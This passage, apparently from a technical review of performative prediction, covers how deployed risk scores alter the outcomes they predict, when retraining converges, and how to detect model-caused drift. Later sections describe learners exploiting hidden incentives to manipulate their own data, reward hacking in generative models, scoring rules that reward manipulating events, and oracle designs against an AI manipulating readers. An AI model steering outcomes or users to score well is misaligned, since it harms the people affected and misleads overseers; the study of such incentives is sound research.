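Liley and colleagues prove a more general result. For patients with given inputs, let h map the current score to the next one. They assume that a higher score leads to more intervention, that more intervention lowers the risk, and that both effects are smooth. This makes h a decreasing function, so it has exactly one fixed point, a score z₀ with h(z₀) = z₀. If the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle unless they start at z₀, and they approach an oscillation between two values. If the response is weak enough to keep the slope safely between −1 and 0 over the range of the scores, they converge.

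In the hospital, the slope is −0.40. It would reach −1 if each extra percentage point of score led doctors to treat another 5% of the patients. At the extreme, a strict threshold makes the treated share jump from 0% to 100%, so h is not smooth and the theorem does not apply. With a threshold of 0.25, there is no fixed point.

A score can also oscillate when doctors change a patient's condition only slightly, if that small change has a large effect on the risk. Liley and colleagues give an example in which the untreated risk is 0.50. By their formula, the next two scores are 0.04 and 0.43, and the score eventually alternates between about 0.33 and 0.09.

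The theorem assumes that the team estimates the risk perfectly each time, using only the latest data, and that every round involves new patients of the same kinds. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence under different conditions. Even when scores converge, one round of retraining may leave them far from where they will settle. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes a partly simulated experiment with a model that predicts whether students will reach a given achievement level. Students with low predictions are more likely to receive support, and the researchers retrain the model on the results. After one retraining, confidence intervals contained the correct values for that round about as often as they should, but contained the values where retraining eventually settles much less often.

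More data does not solve this problem. If the hospital had 10,000 high-risk patients instead of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the first retrained score would be about 0.232 to 0.248, which excludes 0.286.

### Why neither ending is desirable

If the scores oscillate, patients with the same condition receive different care depending on the year they fall ill. If the scores settle, the model is calibrated, but doctors may treat too few people. At a score of 0.286, the hospital's doctors treat 57% of the 200 patients, and 57 patients have the event. At the original score of 0.40, they would treat 80%, and 48 patients would have the event. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If the score settled at 30%, doctors would choose milder treatment than the 50% untreated risk calls for.

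Treating fewer patients also takes fewer resources, so Liley and colleagues compare outcomes when the same resources are used. In their example, half of the patients have an untreated risk of 0.27 and the other half 0.73. With repeated retraining, the scores settle at 0.23 and 0.63, and 42.8% of the patients have the event. If doctors used the same resources entirely on the high-risk half, 42.3% would. The difference is small, but it proves that retraining until the scores settle does not always lead to the best use of resources.

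Liley and colleagues acknowledge that stable scores have a practical advantage because people are more likely to trust them. Naive retraining is harmless if nobody acts on the score. For example, surgeons can use EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of heart surgery, only to inform patients and not to recommend for or against an operation.

### How a better method can perform worse

Retraining with a better method can increase a model's error. Liley and colleagues show this with simulated patients whose risk rises smoothly with the sum of two factors, one of which doctors can change. Their first model is crude and gives a score of 0.73 to patients whose sum is positive and 0.20 to everyone else. Models of this kind have an average error of 0.124. Logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve of the right shape, has an average error of only 0.056 if doctors do not act on any score.

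Suppose doctors act on the crude scores, moving resources from low-scoring patients to high-scoring ones. Two patients on either side of the boundary both start with a risk of about 0.50. Afterward, the one just above it has a risk of about 0.20 and the one just below it about 0.86. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve, which cannot follow this jump, so its average error rises to 0.197. A hospital that compares 0.197 with the crude model's original 0.124 may wrongly reject logistic regression, the better method. Liley and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods on data from the same period.

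### Rising false positives

Retraining can also reinforce a self-fulfilling prediction. In the ECMO example, retraining lowered the estimated chance of survival from 9% to 0%. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using the records of 31,269 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the doctor trusted it, the simulation changed the record to a death, as if the patient had received only palliative care.

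The model's initial false positive rate, the share of survivors it predicted would die, was 20%. With 1,000 patients and 100 deaths, that means 180 false positives. If doctors always trust the model, all 180 die, and the next model's training data contain 280 deaths.

The false positive rate on unaltered test data rose with repeated updates. Adam and colleagues reset the threshold after every update to bring the rate back to 20%, but they had to use records that counted some false positives as correct predictions. The updates raised the scores of their logistic regression model without changing the order of the patients much, so its AUC stayed about the same, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

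In a simulation that followed the order of the hospital's records, a model trained on data from before 1998 and never updated had a higher AUC than one updated every year with feedback. Without feedback, the updated model was better. With feedback, refitting the model on all the data limited the rise in false positives, while refitting on only the past year was among the worst methods. An earlier study had recommended using only the past year because it helped a model adapt quickly when the hospital changed its record system, so a method that works well for intrinsic drift can be one of the worst for performative drift.

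The rise was slower when doctors trusted the model less. Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors whose trust fell as the model's false positive rate on the original data rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another, because the second model's threshold rose so much that the model seemed to be improving. The study, which they call a worst-case analysis, assumes that every patient whom a doctor wrongly gives up on dies, so it shows how the loop works but not how fast it would develop in a real hospital.

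### A larger simulation of intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated both directions of the effect in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using 130,000 intensive care admissions at the same Boston hospital and at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The final version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the losses.

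| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| A team retrains a model for death once after its use | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| A team builds a model for death after doctors have used one for kidney injury | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Doctors use both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy |

These are relative losses, not percentage points. The researchers always set the threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths. In the case with the 39% loss, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms per 1,000 survivors rose from 560 to 730. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

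Vaid and colleagues simulated retraining by dividing the Boston data into ten periods, using a model in each period and then retraining it. They changed the records of some patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if doctors had saved them. The 39% loss came from a version in which doctors saved only 5% of these patients. Accuracy fell after one or two rounds of retraining and then roughly leveled off. Average specificity over all rounds was 0.60 when the model had no effect on patients, 0.48 when doctors saved 5% and 0.41 when they saved 50%.

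The damage is surprisingly large for so few patients saved, and simulated neglect may explain part of it. The simulation turned 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly rated as safe into deaths. With 1,000 patients and 100 deaths, doctors would save four or five people, and about four apparently safe patients would die. To catch 90% of deaths when some occur among apparently safe patients, the team has to lower the threshold, which causes many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms a model even without neglect, but the 39% figure includes it. They also kept the changed outcomes in the records they used to test the new models, so some of the loss may come from the test data and not from retraining.

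They tried two remedies:

- Adding an input that records whether doctors had acted on an earlier prediction. The models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.
- Leaving out patients for whom doctors had acted on a prediction. Such patients are more likely to be at high risk, so the remaining data contain fewer deaths.

Neither remedy fully restored the specificity. In the invented hospital, leaving out the treated patients would remove all 200 high-risk patients and leave only those with a risk of 0.05. Adam and colleagues had more success with a similar remedy. Leaving out everyone the model expected to die worked almost as well as removing only the wrong records. But they kept the original training data in their simulation, and it still included high-risk patients with correct outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that a hospital has to create a hold-out group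 deliberately, because patients who were scored but not treated are not a substitute.

### Several models in one hospital

A model can also affect the data for other models. An alert that prevents a kidney injury may also prevent a death, which changes the records of deaths too. In Vaid and colleagues' Mount Sinai data, 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training set for a new mortality model followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When doctors acted effectively on 5% of the correct kidney predictions, 18 of these deaths disappeared from the records. At 50%, 185 did, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, while its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

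The new model's accuracy depends on the old one staying in use. Suppose that 30% of the invented hospital's patients who have the event die, and that nobody else does. The death rate of the 200 patients is 12% without the alert and 6% with it. A mortality model built after the alert went live gives them a score of 0.06, which is correct as long as the alert continues. If the hospital turns the alert off, their death rate rises to 12%, but the model still gives them 0.06.

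If doctors use two models at once, acting on one prediction can make the other out of date. For instance, a patient who receives fluids because of a kidney alert may then have a different risk of death from the one displayed. Vaid and colleagues counted these outdated predictions as invalid. When doctors acted on 10% of the correct predictions, 118 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 of the mortality predictions became invalid. At 75%, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. Effective accuracy, the share of all predictions that were both valid and correct, fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death.

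Counting outdated predictions exaggerates the harm if many of them are still correct, since a patient's risk may barely change after one treatment. Hospitals can limit the problem by recalculating all of a patient's scores whenever the patient's treatment changes, though they may have to pay for new tests. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

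Liley and colleagues analyze a way to use this dependence, which they call "successive adjuvancy". The hospital keeps the old score, and doctors act on it before they act on the new one. The new score is correct when doctors see it, because it estimates the risk that remains after they have acted on the old one. In the invented hospital, the 200 patients would receive the usual treatment because of their score of 0.40, and doctors could then decide whether the remaining risk of 0.20 justified more treatment. Under simplified conditions, repeating this brings all patients to about the same risk. But the cost of treatment could be unlimited, and in some cases the scores behave chaotically.

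### Retraining in practice

Evidence from real hospitals is scarce, partly because few seem to update their models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed articles on 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had updated only seven (13%). Four of the updates were recalibrations, which adjust the scores to match observed frequencies. If a score influenced those frequencies, recalibration causes the same problem as full retraining. In the invented hospital, it would reduce the score of 0.40 to 0.20.

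Scotland is replacing a risk score that is already in use. The score, SPARRA, estimates each person's risk of emergency admission over the next year. The health service updates the scores monthly, and family doctors can see those of their patients. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version, based on the records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018. It was more accurate than earlier versions, but its developers describe updating such a score safely as an open challenge.

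The bias may be small for SPARRA. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that doctors have no fixed response to a high score and that emergency admissions have many causes. But with the Epic sepsis model, intensive care staff might intervene within 15 minutes and save a life, so an updated score could be much too low for similar patients. Underestimating the risk would also be more dangerous than with SPARRA.

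An update can cause problems even without feedback. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates that gave models additional data, mainly laboratory results, at two US academic medical centers. The updated models' alerts missed some patients whom the original alerts had caught, although no prediction had influenced any outcome. A hospital that finds missed patients after an update therefore has to consider both feedback and the new data as possible causes.

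Regulation may encourage or discourage naive retraining. According to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the European Union treats each update as a new score that needs approval, while the approach proposed in the United States would let developers update without new approval, so bias from retraining could go unnoticed. Balcarcel and colleagues want future rules to require periodic recalibration, but note that this is difficult without adjusting for the effects of treatment.

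## Does repeated retraining settle, and is the result a good model?

Repeated retraining settles if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough. The final model fits the data that its own use produces, but another model might have a lower error once deployed, and neither model is necessarily good for the people it scores. In the invented hospital, the scores settled near 0.286 when doctors responded to them gradually, and alternated between 0.40 and 0.20 when the alert had a strict threshold. Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of when retraining settles, including for models whose inputs people can change.

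### Stable and optimal models

The theory starts from the distribution map D(θ). A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on one record Z = (X, Y), for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. In ordinary machine learning, the distribution of records stays the same, so a model with a low average loss on enough past data will also do well on future data. When the distribution depends on the model, the quantity to minimize is the performative risk:

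PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over records Z from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice in the performative risk because the model makes the predictions and also influences the records used to test them. A model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal.

Teams that retrain solve a different problem. They take the latest data as given and look for the model that fits them best, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization:

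θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(Z; θ) over records Z from D(θₜ)

If retraining a model on the data collected while it is in use returns the same model, that model is performatively stable. A team can check stability by collecting data under its model, refitting, and comparing the new model with the old one. To check optimality, it would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because data collected under a stable model keep confirming it, even if a better one exists.

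### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is

½ + μX + εθX

Suppose the influence of the feature, μ, and the influence of the prediction, ε, are both 0.2. Before anyone deploys a model, heads comes up 70% of the time when X = 1, so the first model has θ = 0.20. Deploying it raises the true rate to 74%, and retraining then gives θ = 0.24. Each retraining sets θ to 0.20 + 0.20 × its current value.

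| Model | θ | Prediction for X = 1 | True rate for X = 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.1940 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| Third | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and is perfectly calibrated. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) and overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points, but its error is lower. Even a perfect forecast of a coin that lands heads with probability p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. The optimal model raises the true rate from 0.75 to 0.77, which lowers this unavoidable error from 0.1875 to 0.1789, while its overstatement adds only 0.0044.

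Retraining does not converge to this optimum, even if it starts there. A team that deployed the optimal model and then kept refitting it would get θ = 0.267, then 0.253, and end up at 0.25 again.

### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex with constant γ, which means that its slope rises by at least γ when θ increases by one unit.
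- The loss is smooth with constant β, which means that its slope changes by at most β when θ or the record moves by one unit.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, which means that changing θ by a distance d moves the distribution by at most εd. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift records to turn one distribution into the other.

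If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single parameter. If two models' parameters differ by d, their distributions differ by at most εd, so the average slope of the loss at any given θ differs by at most βεd between them. Retraining finds the point where the average slope is zero. Because the slope rises by at least γ per unit of θ, the two retrained models are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged and converges to it from any starting point.

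In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by ε = 0.2. The distance shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002, as the table shows. The theorem holds even if the model has the wrong form, so a stable model that is too simple for its data can still be poorly calibrated for some people.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model is at most 2Lε/γ from an optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the record changes. For the coin, this bound is 0.4, while the actual gap is 0.083. The bound is most reassuring when ε is small, but then the model has little influence on the data anyway.

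### When a condition fails

Repeated retraining can diverge if the data respond too strongly to the predictions. Suppose a platform's recommendations make a video's average viewing time equal to 1 minute plus 1.5 times the predicted time. If each retrained model predicts the latest average, predictions that start at 0 go to 1, 2.5 and 4.75 minutes and keep growing. On a real platform, viewing time would eventually stop following this formula because viewers have limited time.

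Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a penalty on large predictions can stop such growth however strong the positive feedback is. Adding δ times the squared prediction to the loss divides each retrained prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the predictions in this example settle at 2 minutes, but the real viewing time is then 4 minutes, twice the forecast. The forecasts still rank videos by their underlying appeal if the feedback is equally strong for all of them, but the ranking can change if it isn't.

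Without strong convexity, retraining can fail even when the model has very little influence. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to the outcome times θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome of εθ. If θ is positive, the outcomes are positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. The outcomes then become negative, and the best θ is 1. The model flips between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. The example is artificial, but in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out that squared loss and log loss, which are standard for prediction, are not always strongly convex either. Adding a quadratic penalty fixes this but slightly changes the stable model.

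Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if the loss is not smooth. The theory is hard to apply to neural networks because their loss is usually not convex in their parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Mofakhami and others that measures both convexity and sensitivity in terms of predictions, which makes the conditions easier for neural networks to meet.

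Thresholds violate the condition on the distribution map because a tiny change in a score can switch an alert on or off. Farina and Perdomo mention the cut-offs in Wisconsin's dropout warnings as a real example. The invented hospital's scores failed to settle for the same reason when its alert had a cut-off of 0.25, and no stable model exists in that case.

Farina and Perdomo show that a stable *mixture* of models exists even then. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Picking at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced gives an approximately stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. But finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when the response is strong, even if the model exists and the response is smooth.

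For the hospital, a stable mixture gives 75% of the high-risk patients a score of 0.25, which triggers the alert, and the others a score just below it. The average event rate is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.25, which matches the scores. Refitting on all past records produced the same long-run average of 50 events a year. The hospital would have only 40 if it kept the original score of 0.40 or used the performatively optimal score, which is exactly 0.25 for every high-risk patient. The optimal score overstates the risk by five percentage points but still triggers the alert.

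### Does training for accuracy reward influence?

Ordinary retraining does not reward a model for influencing outcomes, because each round takes the latest data as given. The reward appears when a team compares models by their accuracy after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the model currently in use:

PR(θ) = [loss of θ on the data from φ] + [change in that loss when θ's own data replace them]

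The first part measures learning and the second measures steering. Suppose a team with the stable coin model switches to the optimal one. On the existing data, the error rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so the new model would look worse than the old one in any test on past records. After deployment, steering lowers the error by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

A company that randomly assigns users to the two models and keeps the more accurate one would therefore choose the model that exaggerates. The test would need about 30,000 tosses per model for the difference in error to reach two standard errors. A large platform could easily run a test that large, but few hospitals could.

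More predictable outcomes can be better or worse for people. In the hospital where the scores settled at 0.286, the 200 patients had 57 events. The score with the lowest squared error is 0.333, which leads to more treatment and 53 events. Preventing events improves accuracy here because the event is less likely than not and becomes more predictable as it becomes rarer. Now suppose that 200 patients each have an untreated risk of 0.90, doctors treat a share equal to the score, and treatment lowers the risk by 0.40. The stable score is 0.643 and leads to 129 events. The most accurate score is 0.611, which leads to less treatment and 131 events. The difference is small, but the model becomes more accurate by understating the risk to very sick patients.

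The same problem affects human forecasters. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting an honest probability. Most of the theory assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Chan showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) that without this assumption, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events.

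In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast is not accurate, even though exactly one accurate forecast exists. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts often had errors of more than 5% to 10%. They showed that for events with two possible outcomes, a rule can be designed to make the error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They also proved that no rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes.

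They also give the example of a newspaper's AI system that publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. Repeated retraining would settle at 10% if the first forecast was below 60% and at 90% if it was above. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same average squared error, 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer 10%, at which the bank probably survives.

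### When does a learning algorithm exploit its influence?

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "hidden" if influencing the data would improve a system's performance but its training method does not lead it to do so. They built small tests to find which training methods reveal the incentive.

In one test, a program predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and therefore easy to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test by predicting values near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With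 this added, programs often predicted more than 0.5, because copies that did so had easier numbers to predict later and were more likely to survive. These predictions were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

In another test, a program repeatedly chooses between two actions. "Defect" adds 0.5 to the current reward, while "cooperate" adds 1 to the next one. A program that optimizes only its current reward should always defect, but population-based training often produced programs that cooperated. Even without population-based training, Q-learning, a common method that learns the value of each action, produced programs that cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. This apparently happened because the programs usually repeated their previous action, so they tended to be cooperating when they received the reward for cooperating the time before.

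Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping", which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another program benefits from its influence. This removed most of the undesired behavior in both tests. But with ten programs and replacement after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and context swapping did not prevent it. Because the researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, it cannot show how much real recommenders change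 people. It does show that changing the training method can increase that influence even when the performance measure stays the same.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, Pan and colleagues (2024) illustrate how feedback from the world can encourage generative models to score well in unintended ways (reward hacking) and cause harm to others that accuracy tests do not detect.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

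One proposal scores only the predictions that cannot have influenced anyone, which removes the incentive to influence outcomes. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an "oracle", a hypothetical and very capable AI system that only answers questions but could still affect the world by manipulating its readers. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. If people see the answer, the oracle receives no reward. The oracle therefore maximizes its expected reward by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the prediction.

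One experiment trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on unpublished forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast, the network predicted 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the design did not reward the network for making it.

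In medicine, this supposed error would be an advantage. Estimating what happens if nobody reads the score gives the untreated risk, as long as doctors otherwise give standard care. But getting that estimate requires some patients to go without the score.

The design also works only if the automatic system can score an answer that nobody acted on. To score an answer about whether a treatment works, for example, someone has to test the treatment anyway. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they read the second answer.

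*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a diagram of two worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. The reward depends only on the second world, so the system gains nothing by changing the first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the answer goes unread only in the model the system uses for planning. No one has to discard real answers, but the predictions are only as accurate as that model.

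### What if the map changes over time?

The theory of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that deploying the same model at different times produces the same distribution. Intrinsic drift violates this assumption, so Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data as a mixture. A share α comes from a distribution that changes for outside reasons, and the rest responds to the model. The stable model then moves over time. Retraining follows it closely if the outside changes are slow, but can remain one step behind if they are fast and unpredictable.

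Outside data can also help retraining converge, because they weaken the feedback. If they make up a share α of the training data, each round multiplies the distance from the current stable model by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the video example, the factor was 1.5 without outside data, and the predictions grew without limit. If half of the data came from viewers whom the platform did not influence, the factor would be 0.75, and retraining would converge.

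The response can also depend on the past. Borrowers may take years to adapt to a new credit model, for example. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe how Brown and others replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes both the new model and the previous distribution as inputs. A stable result is then a model and a distribution that no longer change each other. Suppose the coin's distribution moves only halfway to its full response in each round. The distance from θ = 0.25 then shrinks by 40% per round instead of 80%, but retraining still ends up at 0.25.

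Slow responses are a serious practical problem because, if each round takes years, a team that relies on real data may never complete enough rounds to reach a stable model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

### What if nobody knows how strong the response is?

A team usually doesn't know ε, so it can't check the condition for convergence in advance. Hardt shows that a team can work out the strength of the feedback from two successive rounds of retraining if the response is linear and stays the same over time. In the hospital where scores settle, the first three scores are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.304. The second change divided by the first is 0.064/(−0.16) = −0.4, which is the slope of the response. The untreated risk is then 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.40, which the team has found while still using everyone's score.

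This method is fragile. If a new variant raises the untreated risk to 0.50 after the first retraining, the third score is 0.404, and the same calculation gives a slope of −1.03 and an untreated risk of 0.65. The team would wrongly conclude that its scores will never settle. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails without further assumptions if the response varies over time. Chance can also mislead the team, because with 200 patients a year the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.28, so the team could easily find no feedback in its data.

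Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Collecting such data would require deploying many models and observing the response to each. Most experiments in this field instead add an invented response to a real dataset. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, used credit records and assumed a formula for how applicants change their features. Such experiments can test the mathematics, but not whether real responses are weak enough for retraining to converge.

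### Who benefits from a stable model?

A stable model does not have to benefit anyone. For example, a bank's stable model can correctly predict defaults that the bank's high interest rates helped to cause. Optimal models can be harmful too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Jagadeesan and others about people who change their features to get a better decision. The optimal decision rule under the standard assumption that everyone responds perfectly rationally burdens these people at least as much as the optimal rule under any of a broad class of alternative assumptions about their behavior.

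The framework allows any loss function, so a team could minimize harm instead of prediction error. That requires knowing how outcomes respond to predictions. Outcome performativity makes this easier, because the team only has to learn the function p*(x, ŷ), which gives a person's risk under each possible prediction. Kim and Perdomo showed that, for sufficiently simple classes of goals and models, one estimate of this function can be enough to find the best model for every goal in the class. The hospital could then compare the score that prevents the most events with the most accurate score before deploying either.

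To learn this function, the team needs records in which similar people received different predictions. Kim and Perdomo therefore assume that the data come from a model that randomizes its predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify some cases that don't require randomization, for instance when the predictions take only a few values, but the team must still have recorded the predictions alongside the outcomes.

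## How can one tell whether the model is causing the drift?

To find out whether a model is causing the drift, a team has to compare similar people who received different predictions. The outcomes alone can show that the event rate has changed, but not why. The team can assign some predictions at random or use variation that occurred naturally. Without either, it has to rely on assumptions that it cannot confirm from its records.

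### Why comparing predicted classes proves nothing

Comparing the outcomes of people a model flagged with those of people it did not flag doesn't show whether its predictions influenced the outcomes. A useful model sorts people by risk, so the two groups differ even if nobody sees a score. In the hospital, 40% of the high-scoring patients and 5% of the others had the event while the scores were still hidden. Someone who ran a significance test on these groups would wrongly conclude that the predictions had influenced the outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl point out that classifiers are trained to make the two groups as different as possible.

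The comparison can also miss a real effect. If treatment lowered the alerted patients' risk to that of the other 800, the comparison would show no difference.

Comparing only patients with the same inputs would remove the difference in risk. But a model that computes its score from the inputs alone gives all of these patients the same score, so none of them has a different score to compare against.

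### Why the same records fit two explanations

The function p*(x, ŷ) gives a person's risk under each possible prediction. It is identifiable if only one version of it fits both the records and the team's assumptions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved in 2022 that p* is not identifiable without further assumptions if the prediction is a fixed function of the inputs and affects the outcome.

The hospital's records after deployment fit at least two explanations:

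| Explanation | Risk of the 200 with an alert | Risk of the 200 without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The alert halves the risk | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The alert has no effect | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every high-risk patient received an alert, so the records contain no data for the last column, however many patients the hospital treats. The records from before deployment show a rate of 0.40, but that rate can be used to fill in the column only if nothing else changed in the meantime. The data lack positivity, the condition that every kind of person has some chance of each option, which here means each prediction.

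Adding the old model's predictions to a new model's inputs can make the new model less accurate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this with simulated outcomes based on census data. When the old model was linear and had no randomness, the new model attributed the whole outcome to the old prediction. It then made large errors once a different model was in use, even when predictions had little or no influence on the outcomes. Leaving the predictions out worked better in that example, although the error grew with the strength of the feedback.

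### Conditions that make the effect identifiable

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which the records can reveal the effect, provided that the team has logged each prediction.

One way to tell whether the model is causing the drift is to use randomness in its predictions. A team can estimate the effects of a new model if the old model had some chance of giving each kind of person the predictions that the new one will give them. Some systems already add random noise to their outputs to protect privacy. In simulations, even a little noise was enough, though a team needs more data when there is less noise. If the noise has a limited range, the team can draw conclusions only about models whose predictions are similar to the old model's.

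The second condition is that the model is more complex than the direct relation between inputs and outcome. Suppose the outcome is 2x + 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the model's prediction, x² + x. The records follow the curve 0.5x² + 2.5x. If the team knows that the direct effect of x is linear, the 0.5x² term must come from the prediction, so the strength of the feedback is 0.5. But the records would be identical if predictions had no effect and the direct relation was 0.5x² + 2.5x. The team must therefore already know the shape of the direct relation, which is usually what it wants to learn.

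The third condition is that the model gives only a few distinct predictions, such as "high risk" and "low risk", while the inputs vary continuously. A jump in outcomes where the label changes must then be an effect of the label, as in the comparison of Wisconsin students near the cut-offs. To extend the result to people far from the cut-off, the team also has to assume the label has the same effect on everyone.

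Treatment records can also help. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that a team cannot estimate the effect of deploying a system from data collected only before or only after deployment, unless it can randomize deployment or make extra assumptions. In place of randomization, the paper uses a "domain pivot", a set of variables that the team measures both with and without the system and that account for the system's whole influence on the outcome.

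Suppose that doctors treated 30% of the high-risk patients before the alert and 80% afterward. After the alert, the event rate is 0.20 among treated patients and 0.40 among untreated ones, so the overall rate is 0.24. If doctors had still treated only 30%, the overall rate would have been 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.34. The alert therefore lowered the rate by 0.10. A milder variant cannot explain this difference, because both figures use the risks from after deployment.

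The method fails if doctors choose whom to treat by signs that the records omit, or if the alert also helps patients in other ways, such as by prompting closer monitoring. It also needs records of both treated and untreated patients at similar risk. In the original example, doctors treated none of the 200 before the alert and all of them afterward, so the later records contain no untreated high-risk patients.

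### The checkerboard method

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed their checkerboard method to detect feedback loops that change which cases arrive next. It has three stages:

1. It divides the range of one input into bands and gives neighboring bands opposite predictions, whatever the model would have predicted. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, every band switches to the other prediction. Plotted against time, the predictions form a checkerboard.
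2. For each predicted class, it compares the first and last cases of every trial. It calculates how much the share of correct predictions changed, and how much the share of wrong ones did.
3. It applies a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all these changes together and checks whether those for correct predictions tend to rank higher or lower than those for wrong ones.

The alternation separates the two kinds of drift. Drift caused by the predictions should reverse whenever the pattern switches, while an outside trend, such as a growing number of young loan applicants, is unlikely to.

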